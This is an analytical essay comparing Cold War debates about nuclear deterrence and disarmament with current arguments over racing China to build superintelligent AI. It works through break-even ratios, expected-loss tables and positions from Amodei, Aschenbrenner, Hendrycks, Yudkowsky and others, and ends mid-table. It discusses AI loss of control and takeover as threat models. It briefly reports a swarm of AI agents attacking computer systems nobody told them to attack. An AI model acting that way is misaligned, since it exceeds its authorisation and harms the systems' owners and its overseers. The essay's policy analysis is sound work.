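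The 15-to-1 figure covers only lives lost, so it leaves out domination. Lackey acknowledged that many people worried about nuclear blackmail after disarmament, and he discussed it separately. Including domination can reverse the answer. Suppose a one-sided attack counts as a loss of 1 and a two-sided war as a loss of 15. If deterrence carries a 2 percent chance of a two-sided war, and disarmament a 10 percent chance of a one-sided attack, the expected losses are 0.30 and 0.10, and disarmament is better. Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance of domination under deterrence and a 30 percent chance under disarmament. If domination is as bad as a one-sided attack, the totals become 0.35 for deterrence and 0.40 for disarmament, and deterrence is better. If domination is half as bad, the totals are 0.325 and 0.25, and disarmament is better again.

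The political theorist Russell Hardin and the philosopher Gregory Kavka criticised Lackey's article in the summer of 1983, and Lackey (1983) answered both in *Disarmament Revisited*. Hardin contrasted unilateral disarmament with disarmament by both sides, which the 15-to-1 comparison leaves out.

According to McMahan, Hardin also had two reasons to doubt that unilateral disarmament would make nuclear war less likely. The Soviet Union might attack the United States to stop it from rearming, or it might attack China once American weapons no longer deterred it. McMahan replied that preventing rearmament would mean destroying all of America's many nuclear reactors, and that the resulting worldwide fallout would deter Soviet leaders. As for China, he thought concern for their reputation restrained Soviet leaders more than fear of American retaliation, which he considered extremely unlikely anyway.

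McMahan's reply about the reactors is plausible, but his reply about China is much less so. If the Soviet government was expected to risk its reputation by blackmailing the United States, it might risk it in a war with China too. China had nuclear weapons, so that war would not have been the one-sided attack that Lackey assumed would follow American disarmament, and the 15-to-1 figure would no longer apply.

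Kavka also objected to Lackey's conclusion in an article on his doubts about unilateral disarmament. The two disagreed, too, about how reliable a deterrent had to be. Lackey held that a government must be nearly certain its threat would work, because nuclear retaliation would be so terrible. Kavka answered in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* that the acceptable risk also depends on how bad the deterred act would be, so less than near certainty might be enough. The break-even ratio rests on this reasoning, since a government cannot decide how much risk to run from the size of W alone. The reasoning does not show that the risk was low enough.

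### Kavka's case for deterrence

Kavka doubted that anyone had the numbers to do such a sum. In 1980 he had described deterrence as a choice between a smaller risk of a graver disaster, nuclear war, and a larger risk of a lesser one, domination by the rival superpower. McMahan quotes his account of this choice as one made under "two-dimensional uncertainty", in which the chooser has no reliable figures for how bad or how likely the outcomes are, but is confident about which is worse and which is more likely. Philosophers still distinguish between having figures and having only rankings. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* suggests that the rational response to a catastrophic risk may depend on whether we have numerical probabilities, only comparisons of likelihood, or neither.

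Rankings alone are not enough to compare expected values. Suppose deterrence carries a 5 percent chance of war and disarmament a 20 percent chance of domination, and ignore every other possibility. Count domination as a loss of 1. If war is twice as bad, the expected losses are 0.10 for deterrence and 0.20 for disarmament, so deterrence is better. If war is 100 times as bad, they are 5 and 0.20, so disarmament is better, although war ranks below domination in both cases.

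Another rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. The worst outcome of deterrence is war and the worst outcome of disarmament is domination, so maximin favours disarmament. But it would still favour disarmament if the chance of war were one in a billion and domination were certain, and Kavka rejected it for this kind of problem. Sinnott-Armstrong objects more generally that looking only at the best and worst cases overlooks how likely each is.

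Even some opponents of deterrence disliked arguments that paid too little attention to probability. The British philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985) that a government should not launch even a limited nuclear attack if catastrophe was a "more or less likely" result. When he compared the risks of keeping and abandoning deterrence, he dwelt on how terrible the aftermath of a nuclear war would be. In *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, Lackey (1986) complained that Kenny never properly answered people who thought that war was very unlikely with deterrence and a Soviet attack nearly certain without it. Lackey thought those estimates were false, and that it was better to argue this at length than to say that nobody knew the probabilities.

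Lackey went further in *Reply to Perkins*, part of an exchange about Russell's threats against the Soviet Union. He argued that, for a utilitarian, if the true chance of harm is 50 percent, it does not help that the person taking the risk believed it was 5 percent. He wrote of a neglected duty to collect information and assess probabilities rationally. He was right that ignorance is no excuse for not trying to find out, but there was little information to collect in this case, because no superpower had ever given up its nuclear weapons while its rival kept thousands.

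Kavka proposed a new rule for this situation, the Disaster Avoidance Principle. Under this principle, when someone has to choose between potential disasters and knows only the rankings, it is rational to choose the option least likely to lead to any disaster. Kavka thought that nuclear war under deterrence was less likely than domination after disarmament, so deterrence gave the world a better chance of avoiding both. He concluded that deterrence was permissible on utilitarian grounds, even though it made nuclear war, the worse disaster, more likely.

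Kavka accepted one important limit on the principle. If nuclear war was likely under deterrence, avoiding disaster was "a rather forlorn hope", and minimizing the disaster mattered more. He thought the probability of war was low, but McMahan thought it was significant and took this as one reason not to use the principle.

McMahan also found a gap in Kavka's reasoning. Suppose deterrence carries a 5 percent chance of war and an 8 percent chance of domination, while disarmament carries a 2 percent chance of war and a 10 percent chance of domination. War under deterrence is less likely than domination under disarmament, as Kavka assumed. But the total chance of disaster is 13 percent under deterrence and 12 percent under disarmament, so his principle favours disarmament. To avoid this result, Kavka also needed to assume that war after disarmament was at least as likely as domination under deterrence.

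McMahan thought this further assumption might well be false. He noted that the keenest supporters of deterrence, such as Nitze, had argued that small weaknesses in the American position could let the Soviet Union coerce the United States into surrendering. The more seriously one took such warnings, the weaker Kavka's case for deterrence became.

The principle also ignores how much worse one disaster is than another. Someone following it would choose a 10 percent chance of nuclear war over an 11 percent chance of domination. That makes sense if the two are almost equally bad, but not if war is 100 times worse. Kavka's chooser knows only that war is worse, not by how much. The result also depends on what counts as a disaster. The loss of West Berlin alone would hardly qualify, so someone applying the principle in 1961 would have had to decide how likely that loss was to lead to something much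 larger.

### An infinite stake

In expected value, a 1 percent chance of 100 deaths equals one certain death. If the 100 people in Lackey's story were the last people alive, most of us would no longer think the dictator's two draws were equally bad, because only one of them could end the human race. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) based his case against nuclear weapons on that difference.

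Schell, an American journalist, accepted that nuclear weapons might not cause human extinction. There might be no war, the two sides might not use all their weapons, the global effects might be moderate, and the natural world might withstand even extreme ones. But he thought extinction differed in kind from every other risk, because it would end all human purposes and nobody would get another chance. Even if the probability was small, the stake was infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that people had no right to gamble and must act as though they knew that a nuclear war would end the species.

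If W is infinite, the break-even ratio is too, so no reduction in the chance of domination, however large, could justify even the smallest increase in the chance of war. Schell's argument seems to settle the question without the estimates that Kavka found unreliable.

Every policy carries some chance of extinction. Schell himself shows this a few pages later, when he imagines a world council trying to make humanity safe. The council destroys all nuclear weapons, then the factories that make them, then the factories that make those factories, and finally burns the technical manuals. Nations could still rebuild everything within a few decades at most, because the physics would remain known. Even a fully disarmed world would therefore face some chance of extinction, and American disarmament alone would leave the Soviet arsenal in place. The expected loss is then infinite whatever the United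 States does, so comparing expected losses gives no reason to prefer either policy.

The obvious way to fix the argument is to choose whichever policy makes extinction least likely, but that again requires estimating probabilities. Supporters of deterrence can also use this rule. As Lackey observed in his review of Kenny, everyone agreed, rightly or wrongly, that the main function of deterrence was to prevent nuclear war. The rule also leads to extreme conclusions, such as requiring a government to accept certain and permanent tyranny to reduce the chance of extinction by one in a billion.

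Recent work in decision theory gives more reason to be cautious about rules that prioritize avoiding the worst case. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends the philosopher Martin Peterson's impossibility results, which count against the precautionary principle. Some defenders of the principle had replied that these results did not apply when probabilities were very uncertain or values were hard to compare. The paper argues that they apply in those cases too.

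The philosopher David Lewis (1986), in *Buy like a MADman, use like a NUT*, took a different view of large losses. He considered what a government should do after a nuclear attack has killed tens of millions of people. Our stock of adjectives may be exhausted, he wrote, but it is still worth saving tens of millions more, because the numbers "are not infinite, and not incomparable". Schell could reply that he was writing about extinction rather than a death toll. But extinction could be enormously bad without being infinitely bad, in which case the break-even ratio applies again.

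Suppose domination counts as a loss of 1, a war that humanity survives as 10, and extinction as 100,000. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, that possibility adds 100 to the expected loss from a war. Schell was right that a small chance can outweigh everything else in the sum. But domination might also never end. If permanent tyranny is half as bad as extinction, and domination has a 1 in 500 chance of becoming permanent, that possibility adds 100 to the expected loss from domination.

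| Possibilities included | W | D | Break-even ratio | Most added war risk that a 25-point cut in domination risk justifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither extinction nor permanent tyranny | 10 | 1 | 10 | 2.5 points |
| Extinction only | 110 | 1 | 110 | 0.2 points |
| Extinction and permanent tyranny | 110 | 101 | 1.1 | 23 points |

The answer changes by a factor of about 100 depending on the chance that a nuclear war would end the human race and the chance that Soviet domination would last forever. Both chances are small, and nobody could measure them. Martin found no convincing argument that a nuclear war would cause extinction, and the Soviet collapse suggests that domination would probably not have been permanent. But that kind of evidence cannot distinguish a chance of 1 in 500 from a chance of 1 in 50,000. An analyst who counts extinction but forgets permanent tyranny will find almost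 any firmness reckless, and one who counts permanent tyranny but forgets extinction will find almost any risk of war worth running.

### McMahan's rule

McMahan tried to avoid putting a number on how much worse war would be. He proposed that one policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely. The increase in probability must not be significantly greater than the decrease, and the policy must not have other bad effects that outweigh its advantage. In the simplest case, this principle agrees with the break-even ratio. If war is worse than domination, and disarmament lowers the risk of war by one percentage point while raising the risk of domination by one point, disarmament is better.

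He therefore had to show that disarmament would reduce the chance of war by roughly as much as it raised the chance of domination. He argued that deterrence was dangerous because each side's weapons gave the other a reason to fire first, false alarms were frequent, and the race for new technology never stopped. Deterrence also encouraged other countries to build bombs and kept both sides afraid and full of hatred. He thought American disarmament would reduce most of these dangers, and that Soviet leaders would hesitate to use blackmail because it might drive the United States to rearm and frighten other countries into arming against them.

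McMahan saw that this case would be much weaker if deterrence was already fairly safe. If the chance of war was 3 percent, disarmament could reduce it by 3 points at most. If it also raised the chance of domination from 5 to 30 percent, it would add more than 8 points of domination risk for every point of war risk it removed. His rule would then give no answer. Disarmament would still be better if war was 10 times worse than domination, but not if it was 5 times worse.

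Analysts also have to decide whether to count a limited Soviet attack on a disarmed America as nuclear war or as part of Soviet domination. Lackey counted it as the nuclear war that might follow disarmament. McMahan counted a few strikes meant to force a surrender as part of the harm of domination, and used "nuclear war" only for widespread destruction. Either choice is reasonable, but an analyst who counts the same attack under both headings counts it against disarmament twice.

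The ratio leaves out conventional war, which may have been the most likely result of disarmament. Without American nuclear weapons, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe might have looked less dangerous to Moscow. McMahan answered that the European members of NATO had larger economies than the Soviet Union and its allies, and together with the United States could afford forces strong enough to defeat an invasion. He also argued that people who thought conventional war almost as terrible as nuclear war should expect the fear of it to deter almost as well, though the two world wars are a strong reason to doubt that it would.

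### Choosing how many weapons to keep

Comparing only full deterrence with complete disarmament can make a large arsenal look better than it is. In this example, war is again 10 times worse than domination.

| American arsenal | Chance of war | Chance of domination | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Small | 2% | 7% | 0.27 |
| Large, able to strike first | 3% | 5% | 0.35 |

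Each addition to an arsenal has to meet the break-even ratio on its own. Compared with no weapons, the large arsenal removes 25 points of domination risk and adds 2 points of war risk, a ratio of 12.5, which passes. Compared with the small arsenal, it removes only 2 more points of domination risk and adds 1 more point of war risk, a ratio of 2, which is well below break-even.

Lewis argued that a small arsenal might provide most of the deterrence. He compared a nuclear power to a man who keeps a tiger in his house. A sensible burglar stays away without trying to work out how the tiger would respond at each stage of a burglary, because one never knows what a tiger might do. Lewis thought that the mere existence of weapons that could badly hurt them would deter Soviet leaders, whatever the United States said about using them. He proposed buying only a modest force, which would give neither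 side much reason to strike first. If deterrence failed, he thought the United States should use what was left of that force to destroy Soviet weapons rather than cities, which would reduce W as well.

A small American arsenal is less reassuring to allies. The Soviet Union might reasonably have believed that the United States would not use it to defend Western Europe. This problem of extended deterrence had led Kahn and Gray to want much more than a small arsenal. If a small force left Western Europe exposed, the table's 7 percent chance of domination is too low. If the chance were 20 percent instead, the expected loss from the small arsenal would be 0.40, and the large one would be better.

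McMahan also saw advantages in a small arsenal, at least for a time. He argued that it would make war less likely than existing policy did, perhaps without making blackmail any easier. It would also test how the Soviet Union responded to American cuts. If the United States cut its forces to the minimum and the Soviet Union cut its own in response, complete disarmament would look less dangerous. If Soviet leaders made threats instead, the United States would have learned something about d while it still had weapons to deter them.

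## Who weighs AI catastrophe against Chinese dominance in the same way?

American politicians, company heads and researchers now argue about AI in terms similar to those of Cold War strategists. They fear that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, which might then kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless. They also fear that China will build such systems first and use them to dominate other countries. Building AI quickly may make Chinese dominance less likely, but it leaves less time to make the systems safe. Most of the argument is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks.

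Hardly anyone in this debate says outright that human extinction would be better than Chinese rule. People who want to keep building AI usually say that the risk of catastrophe is small, or that they can make it small. Kahn asked his acquaintances how many American deaths they would accept to defend Europe. Few people have answered the equivalent question about AI, which is how large a risk of losing control they would accept to stay ahead of China.

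### From Andreessen to Vance

In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance in it and the West would not. He thought the Chinese government saw AI as a way to control its population and meant to spread that system of control around the world. He proposed "We win, they lose", the strategy he credited to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War.

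Andreessen saw no trade-off, because he dismissed the idea that AI would decide to kill people. He wrote that AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. If building AI quickly adds no risk of catastrophe, any reduction in the chance of Chinese dominance is worth having. But he does not say in his essay how much risk would be too much if he were wrong about AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took loss of control seriously. He also argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that even a short technological lead could decide a war. His example was the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had only somewhat more advanced weapons but lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be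 as decisive, and that a dictator who had superintelligence might never lose power.

Aschenbrenner believed that a lead would also make AI safer. If the United States was well ahead, it could "cash in" some of the lead by slowing down at the most dangerous moment to work on safety. On this view, racing now reduces the risk of both AI catastrophe and Chinese dominance, much as Kennedy had argued that firmness over Berlin reduced the risk of both nuclear war and Soviet domination. The argument holds only if the American government will give up part of its lead while China is still trying to catch up.

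Vice President JD Vance was less sure that the government would slow down. In May 2025 Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* asked him whether it could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans might then end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He left open which risk he would take if he had to choose. The word "enslaved" suggests an outcome almost as bad as any, but he did not say how likely it was, how long it would last, or how dangerous AI would have to be before he would risk that outcome by pausing.

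Vance has since sounded more certain, saying in Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'* that the United States was ahead and that keeping its dominance would be critical in the coming years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes an even blunter statement from President Trump, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### Amodei's limit on slowing down

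Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and has described both dangers at length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that building AI too fast was reckless, and that not building it might leave it to authoritarian governments. He had come to think that companies must slow down, because AI was now helping to build its successors, and because that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

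But Amodei also wrote that companies in democracies could slow down only as far as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party allowed (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). Amodei expected the Chinese projects to run risks of losing control that American companies were "carefully preventing". Even if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, he wrote, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

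Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed it could be built safely.

Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds by working carefully. He is right, and the same was true of nuclear war. But a government still needs some estimate of the risk that remains when everyone is as careful as they are likely to be. In September 2025 Amodei had put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, but his three reasons for continuing to build include no figure for either danger.

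His estimates of time are hard to reconcile with his limit. According to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If an extra year or two is needed, using up the whole lead would give one year at best. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from extending the lead by denying China advanced chips.

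Amodei proposes both, but they may work against each other. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his September essay asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and that the Chinese commerce ministry condemned it. Amodei's case for a lead isn't only about power. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that if the two countries were evenly matched, each would rationally keep pushing ahead, and almost nothing would stop them. Anthropic has since published two scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is not to waste the advantage they have. The company would also gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but does not make it wrong.

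Critics attacked the plan from both sides. Leavy (2026) criticized it in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei that the United States had other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take precautions. But he objected that Amodei had asserted without argument that good engineering and moderate caution could make the risks very small.

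Bauschard accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had not shown how a Chinese lead would become domination. China might lead in only some kinds of AI, or for only a few months, and drones require factories, minerals and trained soldiers as well as AI. Bauschard also objected that Amodei feared AI might escape human control, yet assumed that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese government. This objection is only partly fair, since Amodei mentioned that the Chinese projects might lose control of their AI. Amodei's argument would be stronger if he said whether he thought obedience or loss of control was more likely, because the case for racing is different in each.

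### "Better dead than Red"

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known attempt at a Cold War strategy for AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They took Kahn as a model, writing that AI also required "thinking about the unthinkable".

They cited the slogan "Better dead than Red" as a warning. They wrote that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. If several countries took that gamble, the result would be "global Russian roulette". The overall risk does rise with each country that takes the gamble. If two countries each ran an independent 10 percent risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19 percent. With five countries,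 it would be 41 percent.

Hendrycks and colleagues contrasted this with the caution of Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American atomic bomb project. Some scientists had feared that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. When Robert Oppenheimer asked what risk would be acceptable, Compton said three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to stay near that limit with AI.

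Compton's limit is a less useful guide if, as they write, he set it after the defeat of Nazi Germany. By then, delaying the test no longer risked Nazi rule, so there was little to weigh against the danger. In his memoirs, however, Compton placed the discussion in 1942, when Germany might still have won the war and built the bomb first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his conclusion that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. He made the same choice as people who preferred Soviet rule to nuclear war, though the regime he had in mind was worse.

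The break-even ratio shows how far apart these attitudes are. Suppose building AI first would reduce the risk of domination by 25 percentage points. Someone who would accept at most a three-in-a-million increase in extinction risk in return would have to think extinction about 83,000 times as bad as domination. An official willing to accept a 10-percentage-point increase would have to think it at most 2.5 times as bad.

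Other writers use the Cold War to explain why governments might run such risks. Rendall and colleagues, who quote the passage about "Better dead than Red", argue that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible governments to cut corners. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. The reason it gives for ignoring the danger is that everyone shares the risk of extinction, but only the winner gets the prize.

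That reason is incomplete. If an American project adds 5 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies, it adds the same 5 points to the chance that Americans die, even though China shares the risk. Ignoring that risk makes sense only if China would create the same risk anyway, because then the United States would give up the benefits of winning without making anyone safer.

An AI race could also bring back the danger of nuclear war. In *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a fictional story on the Effective Altruism Forum, China is about to overtake the United States, and Congress considers an ultimatum backed by the threat of a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Many members of Congress grew up during the Red Scare, and they conclude that it would be better to risk nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell proposed something similar against the Soviet Union, and they expect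 that leaders facing permanent inferiority might consider sabotage or attacks on data centres.

They based their strategy on that expectation. They rejected a voluntary halt to AI development because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and no one could verify that a rival had stopped. They also rejected an American crash programme to build superintelligence, because China could see it from space and might attack it. Instead they proposed that each country deter the others from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, with cyberattacks first and physical attacks if necessary. They thought a country that let AI improve itself at full speed would very likely lose control of it. They gave no probability for Chinese dominance and did not say how bad it would be compared with extinction, though their preference for Compton's limit implies that they considered extinction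 vastly worse.

### Risking nuclear war to stop AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, would accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent that outcome. In March 2023 he argued in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide ban on training the most powerful AI systems. Governments would track the chips used for AI, and if a country outside the agreement built a large AI data centre, the others should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike. He wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs, and to say so openly.

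He argued in the same way as the Cold War strategists, but the outcome he most wanted to avoid was different. He believed that if anyone built superintelligence under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that every person on Earth would die, while a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. If both beliefs are right, his conclusion is hard to reject, because even a fairly large added chance of nuclear war would be worth accepting to prevent almost certain extinction.

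At a White House briefing the next day, people laughed when a reporter read out the article's prediction that everyone would die. Critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for nuclear strikes. He denied this and said he opposed violence by individuals. He meant that states should enforce a treaty with conventional weapons, as they enforce other laws by force, and should make their willingness to do so clear enough that they would never have to.

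That reply corrects a real misreading, but the gamble remains, because bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a nuclear war whatever weapons the attacker used. Someone then asked him on Twitter how many people could be allowed to die to prevent superintelligence. He answered, in a post he later deleted, that enough people should survive to form a viable population with a sustainable food supply. Kahn's acquaintances had been willing to accept the deaths of at most about a third of their own country's people.

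Like Parfit's comparison, Yudkowsky's answer depends mostly on people who do not yet exist. If only people now alive count, extinction would be less than twice as bad as the largest war in the 2022 famine study. Yudkowsky said which outcome was worse, for whom, and why nobody could reverse it. He did not say how likely an air strike was to start a nuclear war, or whether destroying one data centre would prevent superintelligence or only delay it. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent, rather than near certainty, would need to know both before agreeing with him.

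### Would racing prevent Chinese dominance?

All the arguments for racing assume that it would make Chinese dominance less likely. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman challenged this assumption in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accepted the two beliefs that make a race seem necessary: superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and act to protect themselves. But they argued that the same beliefs make racing self-defeating.

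If superintelligence would let the United States disable China's nuclear forces, Chinese leaders would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They could try to steal its results, which would erase the American lead if it worked. If American security was good enough to stop them, they might attack the data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike they hoped would not lead to all-out war. China might hold back if it expected to win the race itself, but then the race would be close, and the United States would have no spare time for safety work.

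Katzke and Futerman also argued that a system able to defeat any army would be the worst one to lose control of. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so AI would have to improve extremely fast to give one country such an advantage. That would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of the country and set up a dictatorship, ending the democracy the race was meant to protect.

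This is a strong reply to people who think superintelligence would decide everything. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to be an important but ordinary military advantage, like better aircraft. That person could want the United States to stay ahead without expecting China to attack, but would also have less reason to think that falling behind would mean enslavement. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war with a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI had begun improving itself very rapidly.

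Katzke and Futerman concluded that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it believed the other would. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. The scores are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If both countries scored only 3 for holding back together, the chance would have to be more than one in two.

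*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed model to test the common claim that no country has an interest in stopping. In the model, two countries choose whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI experts, while pausing allows the greatest possible safety. The best choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning, how far ahead one country is, how much the winner would gain over the loser, and how sure both are that superintelligence is possible.

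The model has four possible results. If catastrophe would be bad enough, both countries pause without an agreement. If both fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, both may prefer to pause but need to trust each other, or the leading country may pause while the other races to catch up. The last result is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to slow down once the United States is ahead.

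Roussel and colleagues allow catastrophe to be much worse than losing, but they do not estimate how much worse. They thought the scope for a moratorium was limited in May 2026 but growing, and cited open letters and opinion polls as evidence that people were becoming more afraid of AI. Polls are poor evidence of how much a Chinese or American leader fears it. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. The American Enterprise Institute, which they cite as a critic, had answered that a one-sided halt would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed to a plan by the Chinese company Alibaba to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion.

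People also disagree about whether there is a race to win. Rendall and colleagues argue that China has not behaved, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and that American companies with a stake in the idea of a race have done much to spread it. If this is right, American racing could prompt China to start competing. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* similarly argues that Amodei, in an earlier essay, ignored the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another.

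A country that won an AI race might not keep its lead. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern Branwen asked advocates of a race what they would do after winning it. Unless a country a year or two ahead used that lead to stop its rival, the rival would catch up. Stopping it might require a war. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* distinguishes the claim that some AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage from the claim that racing would secure that advantage, which does not follow from the first.

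Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told 80,000 Hours in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that superintelligence was probably only a few years away and that none of the default paths to it was safe. His team proposes that the United States and China agree to slow down. He thinks the important question is how to stop China from building dangerous AI without the United States building it first, and that advocates of racing rarely compare their policy with this alternative.

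### How bad would Chinese dominance be?

"Chinese dominance" covers a wide range of outcomes. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, described one of the mildest to the Carnegie Endowment. He worried that if China supplied most of the world's AI, people everywhere would use systems shaped by the Communist Party's values. That would be a real loss of freedom, but people could switch to other systems. Amodei fears military domination, which would be worse, and Aschenbrenner fears a dictatorship that never ends, which would be worse still.

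Soviet domination would probably not have been permanent, partly because rulers have always needed soldiers, police and workers, who can refuse to obey. Aschenbrenner argued that a dictator with superintelligence would no longer need them, because loyal machines could watch everyone, enforce every order and never change sides. Hendrycks and colleagues also warned that AI surveillance might create an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

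Nobody has shown how likely this is. The forum post *China won't win the AI race* asks how much worse a Chinese victory would be. One commenter thought that China was most likely to gain power by automating its industry, and that such a victory would be "less decisive and permanent" than a sudden takeover by whoever controlled superintelligence. If China won without superintelligence, the case for risking extinction to prevent that would be very weak.

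A permanent dictatorship could also be American, and people in other countries may disagree with Washington about whether that would be better or worse than a Chinese one. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu feared a future in which a few companies controlled the best AI and everyone else had only weak versions, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He felt he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race", because other companies would build the technology even if he stopped. His reasoning is similar to Vance's, though Liu works for a Chinese company and Vance wants America to lead.

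Katzke and Futerman made one of the few direct comparisons in print. In a hypothetical example, they counted Chinese military dominance as being as bad as losing control of AI, because a government that cares only about its own survival would see either as its end. They did not endorse this weighting, and wrote that humanity's survival mattered more from humanity's point of view. McMahan's argument about Soviet rule supports their view, since most people living under a dictatorship still find their lives worth living. A dictatorship that could never end would be closer to extinction in how bad it is, but anyone who thinks the two are equally bad has to explain why billions of people living under it would have been better off never existing.

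The table shows what each of the main arguments includes and leaves out. Yudkowsky would accept the danger of nuclear war, while the others would accept the danger of Chinese dominance.

| Author | How bad is losing control? | How bad is the other danger, and could people recover from it? | How much would the policy change the odds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Dismissed the danger | Worldwide authoritarian control; duration not stated | No figures |
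| Aschenbrenner | Serious; no comparison with dictatorship | Possibly permanent dictatorship | A lead lowers both risks; no figures |
| Vance | Not stated | Enslavement; duration not stated | No figures |
| Amodei | Serious; developers can make the risk very small | Military domination; duration not stated | A year or two more would greatly reduce the risk of losing control |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Possible extinction | Possibly permanent dictatorship | Losing control "highly likely" at full speed; no figure for dominance |
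| Yudkowsky | Extinction | Nuclear war; humanity could recover if enough people survived | Extinction almost certain without a ban; no figure for nuclear war |
| Katzke and Futerman | Ruin for everyone | Equally bad for a state that values only survival | 10 and 20 percent, as a hypothetical |
| Roussel and colleagues | Left open; can exceed the benefit of winning | Left open, from no loss to total loss | 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing |

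### Ten percent against twenty

Katzke and Futerman's hypothetical is the best available starting point for a full calculation, although its figures are illustrative. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead and either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. If loss of control and a decisive Chinese advantage are equally bad, the United States faces a 10 percent chance of ruin if it builds and 20 percent if it doesn't, so a government that cares only about its own survival would build.

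The break-even ratio requires dividing the 20 percent between catastrophe and domination. If a Chinese project would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control, holding back leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and an 18 percent chance of domination. Building therefore adds 8 percentage points of catastrophe risk and removes 18 percentage points of domination risk. It is worth doing only if catastrophe is less than 2.25 times as bad as domination.

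The next table changes one assumption at a time but keeps the 10 percent risk from an American project. All the other figures are illustrative.

| Assumption | Catastrophe risk added by building | Domination risk removed | Building is better only if catastrophe is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese project has a 10% chance of losing control | 8 points | 18 points | less than 2.25 times as bad |
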